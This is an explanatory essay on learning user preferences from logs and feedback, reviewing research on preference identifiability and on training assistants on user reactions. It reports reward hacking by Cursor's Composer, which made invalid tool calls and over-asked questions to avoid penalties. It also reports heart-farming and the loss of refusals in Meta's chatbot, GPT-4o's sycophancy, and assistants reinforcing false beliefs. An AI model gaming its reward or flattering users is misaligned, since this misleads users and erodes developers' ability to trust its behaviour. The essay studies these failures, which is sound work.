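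Some kinds of behavior are also more informative than others. In the two-selves model, only the reflective self decides whether to visit, so the number of people who come back contains information that session lengths don't. Suppose the feed in the example has a second, busier user whose time is worth 2 per item. At first both users visit and consume two items each. The platform then raises $p$ to 0.6, which adds 1.5 unwanted items to a session. The first user still gains from visiting, but the busier one would now lose by visiting and so stays away. The average session grows from 2 items to 3.5, so a developer who looked only at active sessions would count this as an improvement, even though total consumption has fallen from 4 items to 3.5.

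Lasting outcomes can be even more informative. Whether code is still in use a month later is better evidence of its value than whether the programmer accepted it. But outcomes take time to observe and have many causes, and a good outcome isn't always what the user wanted. For example, a student who passes the exam may still have hated the hints.

### What the user believed

A user can accept a false answer without preferring false answers, just as a programmer can accept a buggy function believing that it works. Suppose an assistant gives a traveler two times for the last train home, 11:40 and 11:10. The traveler accepts 11:40, which is wrong, and misses the train.

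Suppose a true answer is worth 1 to the traveler and a false one 0, and the traveler thinks there is an 80% chance that 11:40 is right and a 20% chance that 11:10 is. Keeping the 11:40 answer has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for 11:10. But a traveler who valued false answers instead of true ones, and had the two probabilities reversed, would make the same choice. The second explanation is implausible, but the choice fits both equally well.

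A consistency test wouldn't show what users want, because a false belief can lead to consistent choices. A user who wants accurate answers but wrongly assumes that the more confident of two answers is more accurate could choose the confident one every time and pass the test.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function is what the person wants, and the "planner" is how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. An observer sees only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly them.

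The student who always takes the solution instead of the hint could fit any of these descriptions:

| What the student wants | How the student chooses |
|---|---|
| The solution | Picks what they like best |
| The hint | Picks what they like least |
| Neither more than the other | Takes the solution out of habit, whatever they want |

More data would not settle what users want, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Rawat observes that reinforcement learning researchers can often generate millions of examples from a simulator, but even that would not help here.

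When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both what someone wants and how they choose. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program. So the explanation that the student wants hints but picks what they like least is about as simple as the explanation that the student wants solutions and picks them. The explanation from habit is close to the simplest possible, because it does little more than list what the student does.

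A realistic account of a person would probably be much longer than the reversed and habitual explanations. It would have to specify each bias and its strength, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation would then favor the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that their results about the reversed and habitual explanations hold for any "reasonable" programming language, but they only conjecture that the realistic account is longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments.

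People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that observation alone can't supply, which they call normative assumptions. One is that people don't reliably pick what they like least. Revealed preference theory rests on a stronger one, that people pick what they like best. Giving priority to what people want on reflection is also a normative assumption.

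### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behavior, usually by assuming a particular planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines the three most common assumptions: that a person always takes the best action, that they take better actions more often according to a formula like Bradley–Terry's, or that they seek reward while keeping their behavior as random as possible.

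Under all three, several reward functions fit the same behavior. This ambiguity is harmless if the developer uses the inferred reward in the environment where the behavior occurred, but the reward may work badly elsewhere. For example, a user on a slow connection may choose short answers because they like brevity or because they hate waiting. Short answers suit the user in either case while the connection is slow, but if it improves, a user who only hated waiting may prefer longer ones.

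The results are worse when the analyst's model of how the user plans is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a tiny error about how much someone discounts the future can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a user values tomorrow's points at 99% of today's. Adding 1,000 points to the reward today and removing 1,010 tomorrow makes almost no difference to this user, so the analyst can't tell from behavior whether the user's reward includes that change. An analyst who assumes 98% would value the same change at about 10 points, which could outweigh everything the user cares about.

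These theorems concern the worst case. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which using a wrong planner caused large errors, though these shrank as the planner became more realistic. Another team tried to learn people's biases from data and ran into serious practical difficulties. A third found that mistakes about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference, which is a problem for work that relies on logs that don't record those options.

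### When an agent chooses for the user

Some logs contain choices that an AI agent made on a user's behalf, such as which flight to book. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks whether such choices can reveal whose preferences the agent is following. In his Luce Alignment Model, the probability that the agent picks option $x$ from menu $M$ is

$$P(x \mid M) = \alpha \, \frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y \in M} u(y)} + (1-\alpha)\, \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in M} v(y)}$$

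Here $u$ gives the user's scores for the options, $v$ the agent's scores, and $\alpha$ is compliance, the probability that the agent follows the user. Each part is a Luce rule, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options and makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to its score.

The table puts one of Suleymanov's numerical examples in terms of flights.

| | Cheap | Fast | Comfortable | Cheap, if only cheap and fast are offered |
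|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's choices | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 |
| Agent's choices for the user | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 |
| Agent's own tastes (inferred) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

When the full menu is available, the agent books the cheap flight as often as the fast one. If it followed a single Luce rule, it would also split its bookings evenly when only those two are available, but it books the cheap one 7 times in 15. In the model, this discrepancy means the agent is mixing two sets of tastes.

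To find the compliance, let $a$ and $h$ be the agent's and the user's shares, $c$ and $f$ the cheap and fast flights, and 3 and 2 the sizes of the menus. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{a_3(c)\,a_2(f) - a_3(f)\,a_2(c)}{a_3(c)\,h_2(f) - a_3(f)\,h_2(c) + h_3(c)\,a_2(f) - h_3(f)\,a_2(c)} = \frac{1/45}{2/45} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The top line shows how far the agent's choices depart from a single Luce rule, and the bottom line shows how far they depart from the user's choices. Once $\alpha$ is known, we can subtract the user's part from the agent's choices to find the agent's own tastes, which here rank the flights in the opposite order from the user's.

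To tell the user's tastes from the agent's, the analyst needs separate data on the user's choices. With only the agent's choices and at least four options, the analyst can usually recover both sets of tastes but not which set is whose. An agent that follows the user three-quarters of the time produces the same data as one that follows the user a quarter of the time, with the two sets of tastes swapped. The analyst could tell which set is whose by assuming that the agent usually obeys. If the agent's choices match the user's exactly, the analyst can't tell, even with data on both, whether the agent obeys or just happens to agree.

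The method also assumes that compliance is the same for every menu, that the analyst sees each menu often enough to know the percentages, and that the user and the agent each follow a Luce rule. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because decoys and near-duplicate options can make a single chooser depart from a Luce rule, and an analyst using the model could mistake that chooser for two. But Suleymanov derives conditions that the combined data must satisfy, so an analyst with enough data could discover that the model doesn't fit.

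The same formula could describe a person who makes some choices on impulse and the rest after reflection, with different tastes in each case. An analyst might recover both sets of tastes from the person's choices alone, but would not know which set the person endorses.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a conflict between approval and users' deeper interests in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They count a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might agree that strangers are plotting against the user, declare a partner "toxic", or script romantic messages word for word. In 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe form, a potential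 for false beliefs, occurred less than once in a thousand.

To see how users felt about such conversations, they analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted.

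One would expect this pattern if users rate conversations by what they believe at the time. Someone who has just accepted a conspiracy theory thinks they have learned something important. In one group of about 50 such cases, users thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and most never expressed regret. In another group of similar size, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it at once, with some writing "It wasn't me".

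The low ratings for distorted actions are less informative than they look. Sharma and colleagues could identify these cases only from what users wrote in the same conversation. Users often wrote that they regretted the action, so unhappy users were probably overrepresented. Someone who sent a scripted message, clicked thumbs-up and regretted the message the next morning would be counted only as a potential case, and as a satisfied user.

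The high ratings don't prove that users preferred the disempowering parts either. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues argue that the ratings should have been lower if users had noticed and disliked those parts. That is a fair inference, but it applies only to users who chose to leave a rating.

They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses. This didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the reward model hadn't fully picked up the tilt in users' ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. Relying more heavily on thumbs-up clicks could be riskier, a concern illustrated by OpenAI's withdrawal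 of a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

### Evidence from outside the log

A developer who wants to know which choices to trust could collect several kinds of additional evidence.

| Evidence | What it could help to show | When it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment after a delay | Whether the user still approves once the facts are known | The user never learns the facts, or has changed their tastes |
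| Regret | Whether the user wanted what they consumed | A sensible choice turned out badly |
| Outcome | Whether the response did its job | Other causes mattered more, or the user wanted something else |
| Stated goal | Which of two conflicting choices the user endorses | The statement was cheap talk |

The traveler who missed the train would rate the 11:40 answer very differently the next day. The users who adopted conspiracy theories might not change their ratings, so when false beliefs are involved, a developer also needs to check the answers against the facts.

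Kleinberg and colleagues show how a small survey could help interpret a large log. Suppose users say they wanted two items per session, but the log shows they consumed five. The three unwanted items imply that $p/(1-p) = 3$, so $p$ is 0.75 and the platform should distrust its engagement figures. A platform could also ask about satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction eventually falls as sessions lengthen, the content probably tempts users for longer than it interests them. The platform should not aim to eliminate regret, though, because users who never visit also have no regret.

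Treating regret as a sign of a mistake is a normative assumption, though most users would probably accept it. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, periodic check-ins and training on long-term outcomes, but they haven't tested whether any of these would improve the assistant.

Users sometimes make choices that both state a goal and require them to give something up for it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching how many users choose to add break reminders to their feeds as a platform pushes for more engagement. An assistant could similarly offer students a setting that withholds solutions until they have attempted the problem. A student who turns it on and keeps it on the night before a deadline gives much stronger evidence of wanting hints than one who only says so.

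## What happened when assistants were trained on user behavior

Developers who train on existing logs rarely have evidence as good as a student's hints setting. They usually have only a record of what users typed, accepted or deleted.

### Finding feedback in follow-up messages

Before training on follow-up messages, a developer has to find the ones that contain feedback. Liu and colleagues hand-labeled conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations, and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from Chatbot Arena. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 first follow-up messages from WildChat and 43 of the 74 from LMSYS.

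GPT-4o-mini was a poor substitute for hand labeling. When Liu and colleagues asked it only whether a message contained feedback, it was right 42% of the time, less often than if it had answered "yes" every time. It missed nearly two-thirds of the feedback, and almost four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none.

Hand labeling is slow, so the researchers used automatic labels to choose their training data. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on samples of 20,000 conversations. One method trained the model to be more likely to produce responses that users had praised and less likely to produce responses they had complained about. In the other methods, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote a new response to a logged request, and the small model learned to imitate it. GPT-4o-mini received either the request alone or the request with the original response and the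 user's complaint.

The table gives the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short conversations that people wrote as tests, while WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users. Another language model graded the responses. WildBench scores can be negative.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
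| Praised and criticized responses | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave both models their best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench, ignoring the complaint worked better, and Vicuna did worse with it than with no training. Both models improved most on WildBench by imitating responses to random requests, a method that uses no feedback, so the largest gains in the table came from copying a stronger model.

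Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints often express wishes that users left out of their requests. A model that learns to guess at such wishes may follow clear instructions less closely, and WildBench contains many clear instructions. If the complaint "shorter this time" teaches a model to shorten every email, it will do badly when someone asks for a full account of what happened.

Praise can be an even worse guide. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones, and many were jailbreaks, written to get around a model's safety training. A developer who rewarded the praised responses would train the model to comply with jailbreaks.

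### Rewrites and personas

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University got more consistent gains from WildChat. They had GPT-4o classify the user messages and found that 26.5% retried an earlier request and included feedback, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, then rewrote its response using the user's feedback, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the earlier response.

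The WildChat users saw neither text in the pair, unlike the user in the landlord email example, who had read the full email and written the trimmed one. The logged responses came from ChatGPT, and the researchers replaced them with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. The user's complaint was therefore about a response that isn't in the pair, and nobody knows whether the user would have liked the rewrite.

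The second method can use requests that drew no feedback. The researchers had a language model summarize each user's past conversations as a "persona", which might note that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. Llama then wrote 64 responses to each new request, and an existing reward model scored them based on the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair. This method assumes that users' preferences last, since it uses a summary of old conversations to judge responses to new requests.

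To test both methods, the researchers held back the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new response with ChatGPT's original, judging how well it suited the user and the request. Before this training, Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training with the reward model but without personas raised this to 47.9%, and adding personas raised it to 51.3%. Most of the gain, 15.4 of 18.8 percentage points, came without using information about individual users. Personas helped more when o3 judged only how well the response suited the user, raising the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%.

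Even that is weak evidence that preferences last, because the judge inferred what each user wanted from the same earlier conversations. It would favor a response that fitted the user's old habits even if the user had since changed. In a separate study, ten people recruited as judges preferred the trained models' responses to untrained Llama's about 73% of the time, but they hadn't made the requests themselves. The researchers also noticed that some users wanted step-by-step reasoning in math and quick takeaways in everyday advice. A persona can record that difference, but it can't anticipate the changes over time that the researchers saw in other users' needs.

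The rewrites were based on users' suggestions, but their benefit also depended heavily on quality filters. They raised the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering and by only 2.5 without it. The researchers used reward models trained on other data to discard rewrites that scored below the original and pairs of low overall quality.

Developers can also use logs to train a reward model. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat, and it matched or beat conventional reward models. It improved when the feedback came from more users. The Meta researchers also got better results with data from 1,268 users than with a similar amount from ten. This makes sense if the models mainly learn what many users have in common, but it provides little evidence about whether any one user has stable preferences.

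### Comparing a response with hindsight

The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* needs neither a feedback detector nor a reward model. It relies on the model's own ability to respond better after reading a complaint. The developer first records the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in its response. The developer then adds the user's next message to the prompt and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. The training signal for token $i$ is the logarithm of the ratio:

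$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $x$ the conversation so far, $y_i$ the token, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it, and $o$ the user's next message.

The user who asked whether water is wet wanted only a yes or a no, and objected to getting a full sentence. Suppose the model at first gave "YES" a probability of 60% and a comma after it 80%, but gives them 90% and 10% when it can see the objection. The signal is $\log(0.9/0.6)$, or about 0.4, for "YES" and $\log(0.1/0.8)$, or about −2.1, for the comma. Training makes "YES" somewhat more likely and the comma much less likely, so the model will tend to stop after one word.

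If the next message is unrelated, the two probabilities are usually similar and the model learns almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 times 4, and the signal was close to zero throughout the email. This is an advantage over methods that have to classify every message first.

Under idealized assumptions about the user and the model, the signal for a whole response equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalizing term. In practice, the signal measures how the model's behavior changes after it reads the message, which differs from that reward if the model misreads the message or the user is wrong. The paper also warns that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

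The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B's win rate rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard math and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When trained on randomly selected conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval but did slightly worse on the hard prompts.

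The researchers also tested personalization with simulated users. Another language model played a user who preferred concise, casual answers for 250 interactions, then preferred the opposite. The trained model soon reversed what it had learned. An assistant that keeps updating may therefore need preferences to last only long enough for it to collect some reactions. But the researchers chose both preferences and when to switch them, so the experiment can't show how long people's preferences last.

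### Choosing which feedback to use

Some recent systems separate a rating of a response from instructions for changing it. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) extracts both from repeated requests, corrections and other reactions while an agent is in use. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) takes the rating from purchases and the instructions from what shoppers say during the conversation. The two signals complemented each other, and the agent did better when it learned from purchases first.

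An instruction may apply to every similar request or only to one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into parts and has the model sort them into three types. A "Fix" is something any valid response to the request would need, such as a factual correction. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy about kitchens, and a "Null" gives no reliable guidance about the original request. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts in real WildChat conversations as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

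By this count, fewer than one in five parts supports a change to what the model does by default. Li and colleagues trained the default behavior on those parts and used the optional refinements to train a separate component that decides whether a finished response needs further changes. On a test of instruction-following, this raised Ministral3-14B's score from about 66% to 70%. Training the default behavior on both kinds raised it to only 67.6%. This supports treating many requests for changes as local, though the sorting depends on the model's judgment of what each request required.

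*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder problem, called the signal-or-noise dilemma. Feedback that differs greatly from what a model would have predicted may contain valuable information that the model lacks, or it may be noise, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues have the model predict what a good response needs, then compare the prediction with the user's feedback. If the two are close for a group of similar requests, the researchers train a component to answer such requests directly. Otherwise, they usually train one that only suggests revisions to a draft.

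Ordinary training on the same data could make a model worse. On tasks with long inputs and short outputs, a model called phi-4 scored 46.5 before training, 32.6 after ordinary training on preference pairs, and 52.6 after training with the selective method. But the selective method's caution disadvantages people with unusual tastes. If a user always wants legal letters in rhyme, that preference is stable, but a model that predicts ordinary prose would misclassify it as noise.

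The phi-4 scores come from simulated users, who are much easier to learn from than real ones. Li and colleagues used a language model to check whether users' feedback was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. The feedback met all three criteria in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Adjusting for task type barely narrowed the gap.

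### When repeated learning decays

A method that works once may fail when each new model learns from reactions to the previous one. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulations in which a small language model worked each day and trained each night on the attempts a "judge" had accepted. Some runs lasted a simulated year. In most of them, the model shopped for products a simulated user had requested.

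When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp then replaced this judge with a small model that was given only the user's request and reaction. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night. In each of the three, the judge had accepted one to three failed attempts because the user was polite about them. The judge gave full marks to one attempt after the user, who had received nothing, warmly thanked the assistant "for trying to help" and left.

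A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs reached 53 to 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most 10% of their lessons were failed attempts, so bad lessons probably don't explain the decline. The strict judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that was given the outcome. Kongsilp suggests limiting the latter to two a day to test whether having too few lessons caused the decline.

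The judge did worst in a customer service simulation, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. They sincerely thanked it for tasks it had not completed. The judge interpreted the thanks correctly, yet 80% of the accepted lessons were failures. As with the traveler who accepted the wrong train time, interpreting the reaction better wouldn't help, because the customer didn't know the agent had failed.

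These were very small models with simulated users, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase. A larger model with thousands of real users might not decay in the same way. Still, the customer service result is a reason to worry about using thanks as a training signal when users can't check the agent's work.

### Cursor's coding models

Programmers can check much of an assistant's work by running it, which makes coding a favorable case for learning from behavior. Cursor first used the approach on Tab, its code-suggestion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

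$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A model that maximizes this reward will show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, total acceptances rose by only about 1%, since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is 1.01. The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions, which is worthwhile, but the model could achieve this by learning when to show nothing, without learning much about which code programmers prefer.

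Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks. Cursor updates Composer as often as every five hours. In live comparisons with the previous version, Jackson and colleagues found that Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the improvement in users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how precise these small changes are.

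Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward, a problem called reward hacking. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so those examples couldn't lower Composer's reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

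A subtler problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost reward for bad edits but not for code it hadn't written. Asking is often sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't push Composer back toward editing when it asked too much. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain with real users than in simulations, because people who need working code won't tolerate it. They add that raising the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want. Both hacks arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Cursor discovered that Composer was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code, a measure its developers had to devise themselves.

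### Hearts and thumbs

Meta ran a larger experiment with its Meta AI chatbot, where users can tap a heart on a response they love. Hearts are explicit feedback because users who tap them are deliberately judging the response, although *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls them an implicit signal. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on real users. They then trained new versions to increase predicted hearts as well as scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, giving hearts a small weight raised their rate by 9.7%, and giving them three times that weight raised it by 28%.

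If the original rate was 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. Users may have disliked the other 9,987 messages, found them useful but didn't love them, or never thought to tap the heart. Han and colleagues also found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. But people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that getting more hearts makes users stay.

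Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both new versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbot's tone became noticeably bubblier. The reward model also penalized some appropriate refusals, because people rarely like being refused. When training put too much emphasis on hearts, the chatbot began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when they end a conversation on a friendly note, so the chatbot had learned to imitate friendly goodbyes. The earlier correlation of 0.95 couldn't have revealed this problem, because it came from versions that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts.

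In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought user feedback probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable responses.

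OpenAI changed several things at once, so this account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it shows how the usual checks can fail. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' positive reactions and began withdrawing it within days.

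Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, so the problem can't have come from misreading an edit or a repeated request. Many users probably did like the agreeable responses when they rated them. The live test also relied on thumbs and other signs of what users liked, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that pleased people too much. A developer who trains on user approval needs to test the result with a different kind of measure.

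### When training changes the log

Suppose 1,000 people regularly ask an assistant for summaries, and 700 always want short ones while 300 always want long ones. The assistant writes long summaries, so the 700 ask for shorter ones. The developer trains on those complaints, and the next version writes short summaries for everyone. Now the other 300 ask for more detail. The developer could infer from the first log that users want shorter summaries and from the second that they want longer ones, even though nobody's preference changed.

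Users complain about the responses that the current model gives, so once training changes those responses, the same complaint rate can mean something different. This is one reason Cursor collects new data after every update. Tab's training method requires examples from the model that Cursor is currently improving, and older logs contain suggestions that the new model might never make.

Rapid retraining doesn't help if the users change too, because complaints can fall while the model stays the same. Suppose 150 of the 300 people who want long summaries give up and leave. Complaints then fall from 300 in 1,000 users to 150 in 850, or from 30% to about 18%. If the remaining 150 learn to get long summaries by adding "in detail" to every request, the complaints stop.

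Wang and colleagues note that a model may also get less feedback as it improves, because a weaker model often draws more complaints and so provides more training data. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* predicts the opposite, that users will offer more feedback once they know the assistant learns from it. Neither group measured such a change in real users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Bing Copilot users' habits barely changed, which suggests that users could be slow to adapt, but Copilot wasn't retraining on their reactions every few hours.

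Live tests with random assignment avoid part of this problem. Meta compared similar groups of users at the same time, so a holiday or a news event would have affected all of them. But a short test ends before many people have adapted or left. A company could keep a small random group on an old version for several months. If that group's behavior also changed, the new model couldn't have caused the change in that group.

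### What an improvement proves

A log can improve a model without revealing anyone's preferences. The Meta and Johns Hopkins researchers trained Llama on simulated conversations about math in which the user said only that a particular step seemed wrong, and Llama rewrote its solution. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Llama didn't need to learn any user's preferences to improve, because the right answer to a math problem is the same for everyone.

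Much real feedback is similarly useful even without stable preferences. If a programmer reports that the code crashes on line 12, the report is just as useful to the developer even if the programmer's opinion of long explanations changes every day.

Even learning about style can require very little stability. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind its use of follow-up messages. If $R_u(y,x)$ is user $u$'s satisfaction with response $y$ to request $x$, and $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ are the responses before and after the feedback, then

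$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_u(Y_t, x) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x) \mid \text{the user gave feedback}\right] > 0$$

The formula means that, on average, feedback leads to a response the user likes better. It compares two responses to a single request, so it could hold for someone who asks for a shorter email on Monday and a longer one on Tuesday. *UPSHIFT* explicitly allows for goals to change.

Gains in later user behavior are more relevant than benchmark scores, but a chatbot could also produce them by flattering users. Cursor's edits lasted longer and Meta's chatbot earned more hearts after training that rewarded those reactions. These results show that users' reactions were predictable enough to influence, at least until the tests ended.

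Using personas requires the stronger assumption that a user's preferences last from one conversation to the next. A company could test this by building a persona from each user's conversations in spring, then offering the same users randomly chosen pairs of responses in the fall. If preferences last, a user's own persona should predict their choices better than another user's does.
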